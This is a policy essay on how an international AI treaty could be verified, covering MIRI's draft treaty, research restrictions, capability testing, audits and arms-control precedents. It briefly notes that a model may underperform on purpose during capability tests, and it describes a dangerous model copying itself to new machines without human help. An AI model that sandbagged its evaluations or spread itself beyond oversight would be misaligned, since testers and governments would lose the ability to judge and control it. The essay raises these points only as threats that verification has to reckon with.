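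Models published by Chinese developers already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* points out that rules for Western developers alone can't reach these models. Even a treaty that China joined couldn't recall them. This has mattered little so far if MIRI is right that the models published by 2025 were safe enough to leave in use, but it may soon matter more. Downloadable models had a four-month lag in early 2026. If the same lag applied to hacking, which it may not, a downloadable model with Astra's cyber capability would appear around January 2027.

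Keeping the weights private doesn't fully solve the problem, because no other government could confirm that a developer had deleted them. Developers spread copies of a model across many machines during training and save many intermediate versions. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and says a developer could extract weights from its own secure hardware more easily than a thief could. Other governments would therefore mostly have to trust a developer's promise to delete a dangerous model. The rule is most reliable if it is applied before anyone trains the model, and it stops being useful once someone publishes the model.

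Publishing a model's weights is easy to detect. According to Leicht's *Locked Down*, American officials have been considering restrictions on open models. A treaty could require a test before anyone publishes the weights of a model above a certain size. But published models let universities study AI closely and let small countries adapt it without an American or Chinese company's permission. Prakash and van der Linde observe that restricting access to a powerful model reduces misuse but concentrates power, which many developing countries already fear.

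### Restricting research

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict the research that shrinks the threshold. The restrictions would cover methods for making general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, techniques for training them across scattered sites or below the thresholds, and work on better AI chips and better ways of making them. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal. A division of the treaty's technical body would sort the restricted work into "controlled" research, which scientists could do under supervision, and "banned" research, which nobody could do, fund, publish or teach. The division could revise these categories as the science changed.

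Each country would need an agency that knew the relevant researchers and could punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted subjects or now worked on related ones, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations such as former AI laboratories. Informants and their families could claim asylum abroad, and employers could not enforce confidentiality agreements against them.

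Inspectors at permitted training runs would also check that developers used only approved methods. A new and unusually efficient method would be evidence that someone had been doing forbidden research. This may be the most useful check, because a discovery doesn't produce a dangerous model until somebody trains with it. But inspectors would miss a method used only on hidden chips.

The number of people affected would depend on whom governments chose to cover. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. In 2025 David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous computing budget. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main chip companies employ around a million. Interviewing 5,000 researchers once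 a year would require about 20 interviews each working day, which is easily manageable, while interviewing everyone who attends the conferences would require 280.

The draft allows a researcher's own government to supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct, but a scientist on a secret state project would be unlikely to admit it in front of one of that state's officials. Interviews would work better against private projects, or for noticing that a prominent researcher had become hard to find. Barnett thinks a government could find it difficult to recruit top researchers secretly, because there are so few of them. But Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of people could pursue a different approach to AI on ordinary computers, and tracking researchers would achieve much less once AI systems did the research.

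Paying researchers to do other work might help as much as surveillance. In 1994 governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, so that they would have less reason to sell their knowledge. A treaty on AI would put some of the world's best-paid researchers out of work. Employing them elsewhere would be expensive, but probably less expensive than having to find them later.

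### What the restrictions would cost

Governments have restricted dangerous knowledge before, but usually knowledge that few people needed. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The courts have not settled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. Undergraduates, by contrast, learn to train neural networks, and the same advance in mathematics or statistics may improve both a medical model and a general-purpose one.

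A regulator would also have to judge research before anyone knew where it would lead. Google researchers introduced the transformer in a paper on machine translation, which an official could reasonably have classed as a particular application and allowed. To be sure of stopping a similar advance, officials would have to restrict much research that would never lead to one. One of MIRI's own precedents also gives reason for doubt. The United States controlled the export of encryption as if it were a weapon until 1996, and people now rely on encryption whenever they pay online.

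The surveillance is at least as troubling. Officials would question people and track their jobs because of what they knew, even if they had done nothing wrong. A dictatorship could easily use a register of scientists who must account for their work for other purposes. Barnett warns that researchers could undermine the restrictions by moving to countries that refused to cooperate, so governments would be tempted to control where scientists travel. MIRI also wants severe penalties available, and suggests that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Leicht describes a large group of people who find such interventions almost as appalling as the dangers they are supposed to prevent.

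Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They argue that it is unavoidable here because if governments limit only computing or only algorithms, developers will advance through the other. They want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, with the same safeguards against abuse as the rest of the agreement. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research, and that biologists agreed in 1975 to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Their best reply on privacy is that if algorithms kept improving, governments that still wanted to prevent superintelligence would have to monitor far more people's computers, so watching a few thousand specialists now might intrude less.

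This is persuasive to someone who believes the world must postpone superintelligence for decades, but much less so to someone who wants a pause of a few years or a ban on one or two capabilities. Governments could leave research alone and accept that the chip limit would gradually lose its effect. They did something similar in 1963. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. The treaty they signed left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. Barnett thinks that restraining AI progress for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research. He would be right at the sixtyfold rate, but at the threefold rate a treaty that stopped training well short of the danger might last several years without such limits.

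Governments could also influence research in milder ways. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests that governments define the point at which automated AI research becomes seriously risky. If companies passed that point, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would not require interrogating scientists. But the proposal is for American policy, and China would find it hard to confirm that an American company had reassigned its staff. Fist and colleagues are also unsure whether slowing down is worth the risk of bad regulation.

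### What a capability test can establish

A ban on a capability would avoid some of these problems, because it would cover a dangerous model however little computing went into it. But somebody would have to test the model. If testers get it to break into a well-defended network, it has that ability, but if they fail, it may still have the ability and they may have used the wrong prompts, given it poor tools or stopped too soon. A model may also underperform on purpose, or its developer may make it do so, so even skilled testers can't treat a poor result as proof of safety.

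AI companies recognise part of this problem. METR, which evaluates frontier models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the companies' safety policies share an intention to test models in a way that doesn't underestimate them. The policies also set out when to test, for example during training, before deployment and afterwards. Treaty testers would need to go further and try training the model themselves, since anyone who obtained the weights could do that. They would also have to repeat their tests as better tools appeared.

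Testing would not replace chip counts either. A test covers only the model the developer hands over, and a government that wanted to cheat would hand over a different one. Inspectors would need records of chip use to find out what other models existed, and a fingerprint of the weights to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use.

Rivals would also have to trust each other's tests, possibly without seeing them. A realistic test of a model's hacking ability may contain working attacks, and a good test of whether it can help with biological weapons may contain knowledge that the treaty is meant to keep from people. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) recommends that the government publish the thresholds that trigger a review and keep its test methods secret. American export controls have worked this way for decades, with public figures for the strength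 of encryption and the speed of processors. Two governments could do the same by agreeing on a public threshold and running their own secret tests in a trusted computing cluster. This would become difficult if one side announced that the other's best model had crossed the threshold, because the other side could not examine the test.

### Who would run the tests

Few governments could do this work well now. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House adviser on AI, says that senior officials dismissed the centre's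 new head within days in 2026, and that its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of a period when new models were causing alarm.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to design a system under which developers would give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. De Mooy writes that the White House intends to keep that system secret. The NSA has useful expertise in hacking, but China would have little reason to believe the agency's findings about American models and would be very unlikely to let it examine Chinese ones.

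An international body could start with more credibility, but without the necessary powers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states and long experience of inspections, and in March 2026 it published a report on AI's implications for its work. But it can't make AI companies submit their evaluations or consult it before releasing a model, as Sofi (2026) explains in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*.

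Private evaluators could supply some of the missing staff. Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and wants the government to be able to block a model's release and even its training or internal use. A bipartisan American bill, the FRONTIER Act, would embed outside evaluators in AI companies and has OpenAI's support, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The voluntary accord that leading developers made with the White House in September 2026 is less demanding because each company chooses its own auditor. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes this because it avoids the problems of government licensing.

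Critics doubt that such evaluators would be independent. Hot Air, an opinion site strongly hostile to Amodei, contends that the field of AI safety is so entangled with Anthropic through funding and personal connections that Anthropic's associates would supervise its competitors. Even if that account is wrong, there is reason to want evaluators whose income doesn't depend on the companies they examine. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, argues that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour unless somebody can act on what they find. A treaty would require more independence and stronger enforcement. China would not accept the word of an auditor chosen and paid by an American company, and an adverse finding would have to oblige the American government to act.

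### Auditing how developers work

Outsiders can check how a developer makes a model as well as test the result. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. A rule of this kind might require a developer to run certain tests halfway through training, or to protect the weights with specified security measures. It is much easier for an auditor to confirm that a company took these steps than to confirm that its model is harmless.

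The auditor's conclusions are therefore limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" to clarify what each kind of audit can and can't establish. It recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Reaching even these levels would require many more auditors, credible supervision of them, and incentives that reach developers in other countries.

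OpenAI could have passed an audit of its procedures and still released Astra, because its own rules allowed the release. Process audits would strengthen a treaty only if the treaty also specified which test results require a developer to stop.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make it harder or impossible for governments to restrain AI later, and judges how easily each could be reversed. He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help create another model that could, or do either after being modified. The table gives his judgments on some of these developments and the signs of them that had appeared by early December 2026.

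| Development | Reversible? | Already visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread too widely to track | With difficulty | Partly: smuggling and growing stocks in smaller countries, but large data centres still hold most capacity |
| Training across many small sites | With difficulty | Partly: large companies and small groups keep publishing better methods |
| Algorithms keep improving | Almost impossible | Yes |
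| Heavier inference, or a new approach to AI | Almost impossible | Heavier inference, yes; a new approach is speculative |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | Arguable since Astra |
| The weights of such a model get out | Almost impossible | No known case |
| Society comes to depend on AI | With difficulty | Partly: companies are investing heavily on the assumption of further progress |
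| States refuse inspections | Yes | Yes: neither Washington nor Beijing has offered them |

The political obstacles are the most obvious today, but they are also among the easiest to reverse, since leaders can change their minds after an accident. Leaders can't make researchers forget an algorithm, though, or retrieve a file that has spread to thousands of computers. The worst case is a dangerous model that could copy itself and find new machines to run on without human help. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers stopping such a model with electromagnetic pulses or by shutting down the global internet, and he doubts that even these measures would be enough.

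Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. That is reasonable for measures that impose little burden. He recommends, for example, that developers report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and chip stocks to their governments, and that the United States and China exchange information about their large data centres and their progress. The same ignorance makes burdensome measures such as a research ban harder to justify, because a government could impose one years before it was needed, or after it had stopped being useful.

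## What weak verification does to an agreement

Any early agreement on AI would have gaps in its checks, such as a few hundred undeclared chips or a model that a developer never showed the testers. These gaps can do harm even if nobody uses them to cheat. A government may refuse to sign because it expects its rivals to cheat. Negotiators who want its signature may then limit the text to what inspectors can check, as they did in 1963 when they left underground explosions out of the nuclear test ban. Governments that do sign may keep a secret programme going in case the others have one. Some will cheat for advantage without anyone noticing. A government that obeys every rule may be unable to prove it, so its rivals may punish it anyway.

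### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

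The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines, did much of the work, and the programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials didn't believe them, but the convention gave them no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

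Weak verification made it much less risky for the Soviet Union to expand its biological weapons programme, which was older than the Biological Weapons Convention. It also encouraged the Soviets to hedge against American cheating. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were secretly running a programme too. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but the convention gave the United States no good way to prove this to the Soviets.

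Governments began negotiating a system of checks for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995. Under the draft they had by 2001, members would have declared certain laboratories and factories, received occasional visits and allowed investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it that July, and the convention was left without any such system. American officials argued that the checks would rarely catch a determined cheat but would let foreigners see into biodefence laboratories and drug companies. The objection was serious because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a laboratory can destroy a culture before visitors arrive. But even modest checks might have made a weapons programme as big as the Soviet Union's much harder to hide.

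The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. In December 2022 its members set up a working group to strengthen it, whose subjects include compliance and verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, calls the present moment "a defining test" for the convention in its post *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Lopez Conte (2026) reports in *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has held meetings on how science and technology could help. On 25 November Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argued that any new measures must also cover AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture and equipment. Members therefore have more dangers to consider than in 2001,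 and still have no agreed way to check for any of them.

The nearest thing to an inspection is a procedure that lets the UN Secretary-General investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. It wouldn't have exposed Biopreparat, because nobody had used the weapons it was making. In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked for a review of the procedure's 1989 rules, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. New rules could improve investigations or make them easier to obstruct. Governments that accuse Russia of using chemical weapons will probably suspect that it wants to obstruct investigations.

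### Missile and chemical weapons inspections

Hostile powers sometimes accept inspectors. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from the other side watched.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on inspections for a missile treaty. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but the treaty covered smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which inspectors had to check on the ground. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, American negotiators proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. Officials in Washington then concluded that they could not accept their own proposal because of what Soviet inspectors might learn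 in American factories. In the second round, the Americans proposed access to only one production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. They knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations, but judged that the inspections would reveal enough.

Soviet leaders also changed their minds about inspections, deciding that their generals objected more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, which fits a new book by Vaynman. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, the book finds that uncertainty from political change at home, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

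The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired in 2001, although the treaty's missile ban continued. American intelligence agencies later detected Russia testing a cruise missile that the United States considered a violation, but the United States had no right to examine the missile, and Russia denied breaking the treaty. The United States left the treaty in 2019, and Scher and colleagues note that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it either. A ban on AI capabilities would need inspections for as long as the ban lasts.

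The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In 2023 its inspectors finished checking the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats* quotes a British defence official, Damian Johnson, calling this work "one of the great success stories of international arms control". In the same speech he accused Russia of continuing to use chemical weapons and said Syria needed help to eliminate what remained of the Assad government's programme.

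Inspectors oversaw the destruction of the chemical weapons stocks that Syria and Russia declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later found that its air force had used sarin in 2017. In September 2017 the inspectorate confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, attackers in England poisoned a former Russian spy with Novichok, a nerve agent that Russia had not declared. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that in July Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denies responsibility. Inspectors who only counted chips in declared data centres could be deceived in the same way.

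The convention does allow any member to demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory. The inspectorate's executive council can block one only if three-quarters of its members vote against it. Yet no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A government that requests one will be embarrassed if it sends inspectors to the wrong building, and may expose a spy if it sends them to the right one.

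MIRI's draft treaty on AI includes a weaker version of this idea. The suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council approved, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors, and would receive at most 20 such visits a year. Each country would also gather its own intelligence, so the other side would still have some information after a veto. Still, the chemical convention's rule seems better, although it would require a larger council.

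### Why an honest government may refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government that isn't cheating may have reason to keep inspectors out, because inspectors who check a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to let inspectors see enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspectors' government would rather exploit what they have learned than keep to the deal. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements, and then no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

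In their model, one state could arm in secret while another watches it. The state being watched will not cheat covertly if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which can be used to reward compliance. W − V is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than under punishment, k is the cost of the programme, and δ reflects how much states care about the future. The left side is the reward a cheat expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

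More access for inspectors raises τ, which makes cheating less attractive. But if that access would also help the watching state in a war, the watched state will accept only limited access. The model implies that without this side effect, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because a state could let inspectors see everything. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both sides can arm.

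The treaties between the world wars fit this account. Naval powers limited their battleships without inspections, because spies could easily spot a huge ship that took years to build. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain opposed. Its officials feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies Britain had, and that France would then stop relying on British protection.

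Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Many American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the lack of evidence did not reassure them because Iraq had concealed so much before. The United States invaded in 2003.

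Coe and Vaynman believe that Iraq would have accepted full inspections if they had not endangered the regime, and that this would have prevented the war. Nobody can test that claim. The American government had other reasons to want Saddam gone, and Iraq did intend to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. But the case is a warning about the suggestion by Baker and colleagues that an AI treaty could presume that a state which refuses to cooperate with inspectors has broken the rules. This would prevent a state from hiding violations by refusing inspections, but it would also have treated Iraq as a violator.

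China could come under similar suspicion through no fault of its government. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country, and the government may not know where they all are. Even 100,000 chips could exceed MIRI's training limit within a day, and China could not prove that none were being used in a secret project. Scher and colleagues suggest paying owners who sell their chips or move them to monitored sites, and buying broken chips so that officials can confirm their destruction. An amnesty for smuggled chips would probably make these measures more effective.

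### Whether the argument holds for data centres

Large data centres take a long time to build and need conspicuous power lines, so rivals can learn a good deal about them from outside the country. The MIRI draft would forbid parties to interfere with this kind of monitoring or deliberately hide from it, a rule borrowed from a treaty on missile defences. The trade-off is therefore mild for counting chips in large data centres.

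The problem becomes much more severe when inspectors need to know what the chips are doing, because companies use the same chips for ordinary business as for a forbidden training run. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma that states may want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. To tell the two uses apart, inspectors have to look closely at the work, and some of it may belong to an intelligence agency. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer where civilian firms with no role in security own the sites. American data centres fit that description less well now that the Defense Department buys from the leading AI companies, and Chinese ones fit it even less well because the Chinese government keeps more of what happens in the country secret.

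AI inspectors could also steal a model's weights or training methods. A check designed like the INF sensor, to establish one fact and reveal nothing else, could reduce this danger. A trusted computing cluster is meant to work this way. The plan in AI Frontiers to put inspectors inside AI companies is closer to the American proposal of the early 1980s. American officials might like the plan much less once they considered that it could put Chinese inspectors inside OpenAI.

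The model also makes two assumptions that fit AI poorly. The first is that everyone learns at once when a state has armed successfully. But a government could keep an AI system secret while using it, which would make cheating more attractive. The second is that monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never produces false evidence against an honest state. An unusual pattern of power use in a data centre could easily produce such evidence.

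### How likely detection has to be

A simpler calculation shows how good the checks have to be. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats unseen, and loses L if others catch it in time to stop it. If the chance of timely detection is p, the government can expect (1 − p)G − pL from cheating. This is negative, so cheating doesn't pay, when:

p > G / (G + L)

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real values for AI. If G is 4 and L is 1, the chance of timely detection has to exceed 80 per cent. Three independent methods that each catch half of all violations would together catch 87.5 per cent, which is enough.

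But the methods may all miss the same kind of plan, such as one in which a small, loyal team uses unrecorded chips. If a fifth of cheating plans escape all three methods, the chance of detection falls to 70 per cent and cheating becomes worthwhile again. Adding methods with the same weakness wouldn't solve this, because even catching every other plan would only raise the chance to 80 per cent. A heavier penalty could, but it would have to raise L from 1 to more than 1.7. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that a government picks its plan at random, whereas one that knew which plans were safe would choose one of them.

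Detection also has to come before the violator gets what it wants. A thousand H100s could reach MIRI's limit in about a month. If inspectors visited monthly and noticed a violation half the time, they might get only one chance. A limit that took three months to reach would give them three chances, which is another reason to prefer a higher limit.

The loss L depends on whether anyone acts on what inspectors find. National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a paper from an American think tank, argues that the US government is "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If governments always stopped a violation they discovered but imposed the penalty only half the time, the average L would fall to 0.5. The required chance of detection would then rise to 89 per cent, slightly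 more than the three independent methods provide.

Inspectors could catch more cheats by accusing states on weaker evidence, but that would also weaken deterrence, because a government that expects punishment even if it is honest has less reason to be honest. If honest states faced a chance f of wrongful punishment, the threshold would become (G + fL) / (G + L). If f were one in five, the threshold would rise from 80 to 84 per cent.

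### Bans that need little checking

Weak checks are enough if a state would gain very little by cheating. With G at 0.25 and L at 1, a 20 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter it. The ban on blinding lasers, which few armies wanted, seems to have held without any verification procedure. Nixon could give up biological weapons before any treaty required it because his advisers saw little military use for them and the United States had nuclear weapons. The Soviet government valued biological weapons far more highly, so negotiators can't assume that a rival shares their view of what is worth having.

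The gain from cheating also depends on how strict the limit is. Coe and Vaynman point out that an agreement allowing a state 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowing none, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. Similarly, a secret model would give a state less advantage if the treaty let both sides keep models almost as good.

| AI restriction | Gain from secret cheating | Chance of noticing a breach | Would weak checks be enough? |
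|---|---|---|---|
| No public release of models that help amateurs make pathogens | Small, since the release would endanger people at home too | High | Probably |
| No AI control over nuclear launches | Small, except for a government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders | Very low | Perhaps, while both sides fear accidents |
| No training far above today's frontier | Possibly very large | Fairly high in large data centres | No |
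| No possession of models with Critical cyber capability | Large for armed forces and spies | Low | No |
| No superintelligence | Depends on whether leaders expect to control it | Uncertain | Only if all the leading powers fear it |

The ban on releasing models that help with pathogens is the most promising of these. It would become much harder to verify if it also covered possession, because a government could keep such a model in a secret laboratory and say it was for defence.

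Superintelligence is unusual because the gain from building it in secret depends so heavily on what leaders believe. A government that expected to lose control of it would have nothing to gain and might hold back without inspections, but one that expected to keep control would see an enormous advantage. Persuading one government of the danger is therefore not enough, because it would still need evidence that its rival was equally worried.

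### Building an agreement in stages

Until verification improves, negotiators can concentrate on promises that others can check. Governments could declare their large data centres, give notice of very large training runs, and stop companies from publishing the weights of models that fail an agreed test. But a modest agreement could become permanent. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allowed underground nuclear tests, and the nuclear powers continued them for decades. Negotiators could reduce this risk by setting dates to try new verification methods and then reconsider the limits.

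The United States and the Soviet Union improved verification after they agreed on a limit. In 1974 they signed a treaty to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, but the Americans doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately, and did not ratify it. In 1988 each country let scientists from the other measure an explosion at its own test site, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that rivals could manage some of the risks of AI by working together on safety, but warns that cooperation brings its own risks. A joint trial of a monitoring device on old chips, away from any important data centre, would probably bring few such risks.

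The staged plan in Appendix C of the MIRI draft builds up verification in much the same way. The United States and China would begin researching it in the first stage, develop prototypes in the second, and test ways of checking how chips are used in the third. Limits would first apply in the fourth. The two countries' annual reports to each other would leave out weights and algorithms. In the fifth stage, governments would use the time gained to work out how to build superintelligence safely, and in the sixth they would build it. When gathering chips into monitored sites, officials would start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could be used to break a limit fastest.

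Scher and colleagues offer these stages as a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend them. They give no timetable, which is a weakness because chips spread and algorithms improve while governments build confidence in each other. The final limit may therefore become harder to verify than at the start. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have spent more than fifty years at something like a first stage.

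Some early steps would be useful even if no agreement followed. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States may lead in testing and safeguards today but can't count on keeping that lead, so both countries would gain by sharing new methods. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, however, argues that how to enforce an agreement hardly matters until both sides are open to making one. That is true of a binding limit on AI today, but the talks of the 1980s suggest that willingness can change quickly, and governments that had already tested their inspection methods could then move faster.

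### A promise not to use an advantage

A government could also try to reassure its rivals on its own. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could show that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest worry that a rival that expected such a threat might attack first. Their proposal would not limit what American companies build, so it is not a substitute for a treaty on capabilities.

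They identify two reasons why such a promise is hard to believe. A penalty that matters to the United States now might seem trivial once AI had made the country far more powerful, and a restrained government today might give way to an aggressive one later. In their simplest model, a promise works only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain from dominating its rival. Spending money now to show good intentions doesn't help, because an aggressive government would spend the same amount to avoid an attack while it built up its strength.

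Patell and Guest suggest several modest measures, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more say over a first strike. They accept that no single measure would be enough. A future president could reverse many of them. A stronger guarantee would be to build AI that lacked the threatening abilities or refused to use them. But rivals would have to confirm that the known systems were as described and that there were no secret ones, so the United States would face the same verification problems as under a treaty.

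Their best argument is that partial reassurance may be enough. Rivals don't know whether AI can give one country such a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get it, or whether the United States would use that advantage against them. Given that uncertainty, even imperfect evidence of restraint could make a preventive attack less likely. That is plausible, but a Chinese government that felt safe from destruction might still race to avoid falling behind. The promise also would not make an accident less likely.

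One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas could be useful in a treaty. The United States would put many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest see two main difficulties: deciding how many chips would be enough, and stopping a much stronger United States from taking them back by force. If China also placed chips abroad, inspectors could check those chips without entering either country, and each government would have more to lose by cheating. In the example with a 70 per cent chance of detection, the chips would have to be worth a little over 0.7 to the cheat to deter cheating, on the scale where an undetected violation is worth 4. Both governments would also have to trust the host, and few countries could resist pressure from either.

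## Acting on a suspected violation, and leaving the agreement

The first sign of a violation is usually a discrepancy, such as missing chips or a data centre that draws more power than its declared work needs. Other governments then have to decide whether to ask questions, send inspectors or impose a penalty, and the suspected state may be able to block any of these steps. Governments have faced the same decisions over nuclear weapons for decades.

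### From suspicion to penalty

In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) analysed samples from North Korea, then a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and concluded that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea's explanation did not convince them. In February 1993 the agency's director general requested a special inspection of two sites where American satellite photographs suggested hidden nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and the following month it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the agency's board, which can decide such matters by majority, found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement and referred it to the UN Security Council.

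No single government could have stopped the board from making its finding, even though North Korea could keep the inspectors out. In the Security Council, by contrast, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. China opposed sanctions, so the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider. The Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme in October 2006, after North Korea tested a bomb.

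Scher and colleagues drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties for the procedure in MIRI's draft, but gave the decisions to different people.

| Step | Nuclear safeguards | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for an explanation | IAEA inspectors | Any party; the suspect must acknowledge within 36 hours and explain within 5 days |
| Short-notice inspection | The IAEA requests it, but the state can refuse entry | The Executive Council, by consensus; the state must open the site within 24 hours |
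| Finding of a violation | IAEA board, by majority | The Executive Council, by consensus |
| Penalty | Security Council, subject to five vetoes | The Executive Council can require more monitoring or the surrender of chips, and call for sanctions |
| Force | Security Council, or a state claiming self-defence | Any party, with a review afterwards |

The United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites, as well as findings against them and any penalty. Another version of the text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, avoids this with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no vetoes, and a majority of the 15 could order an inspection. Eight other governments could therefore send inspectors into an American laboratory, which is a good reason to doubt that the United States would sign.

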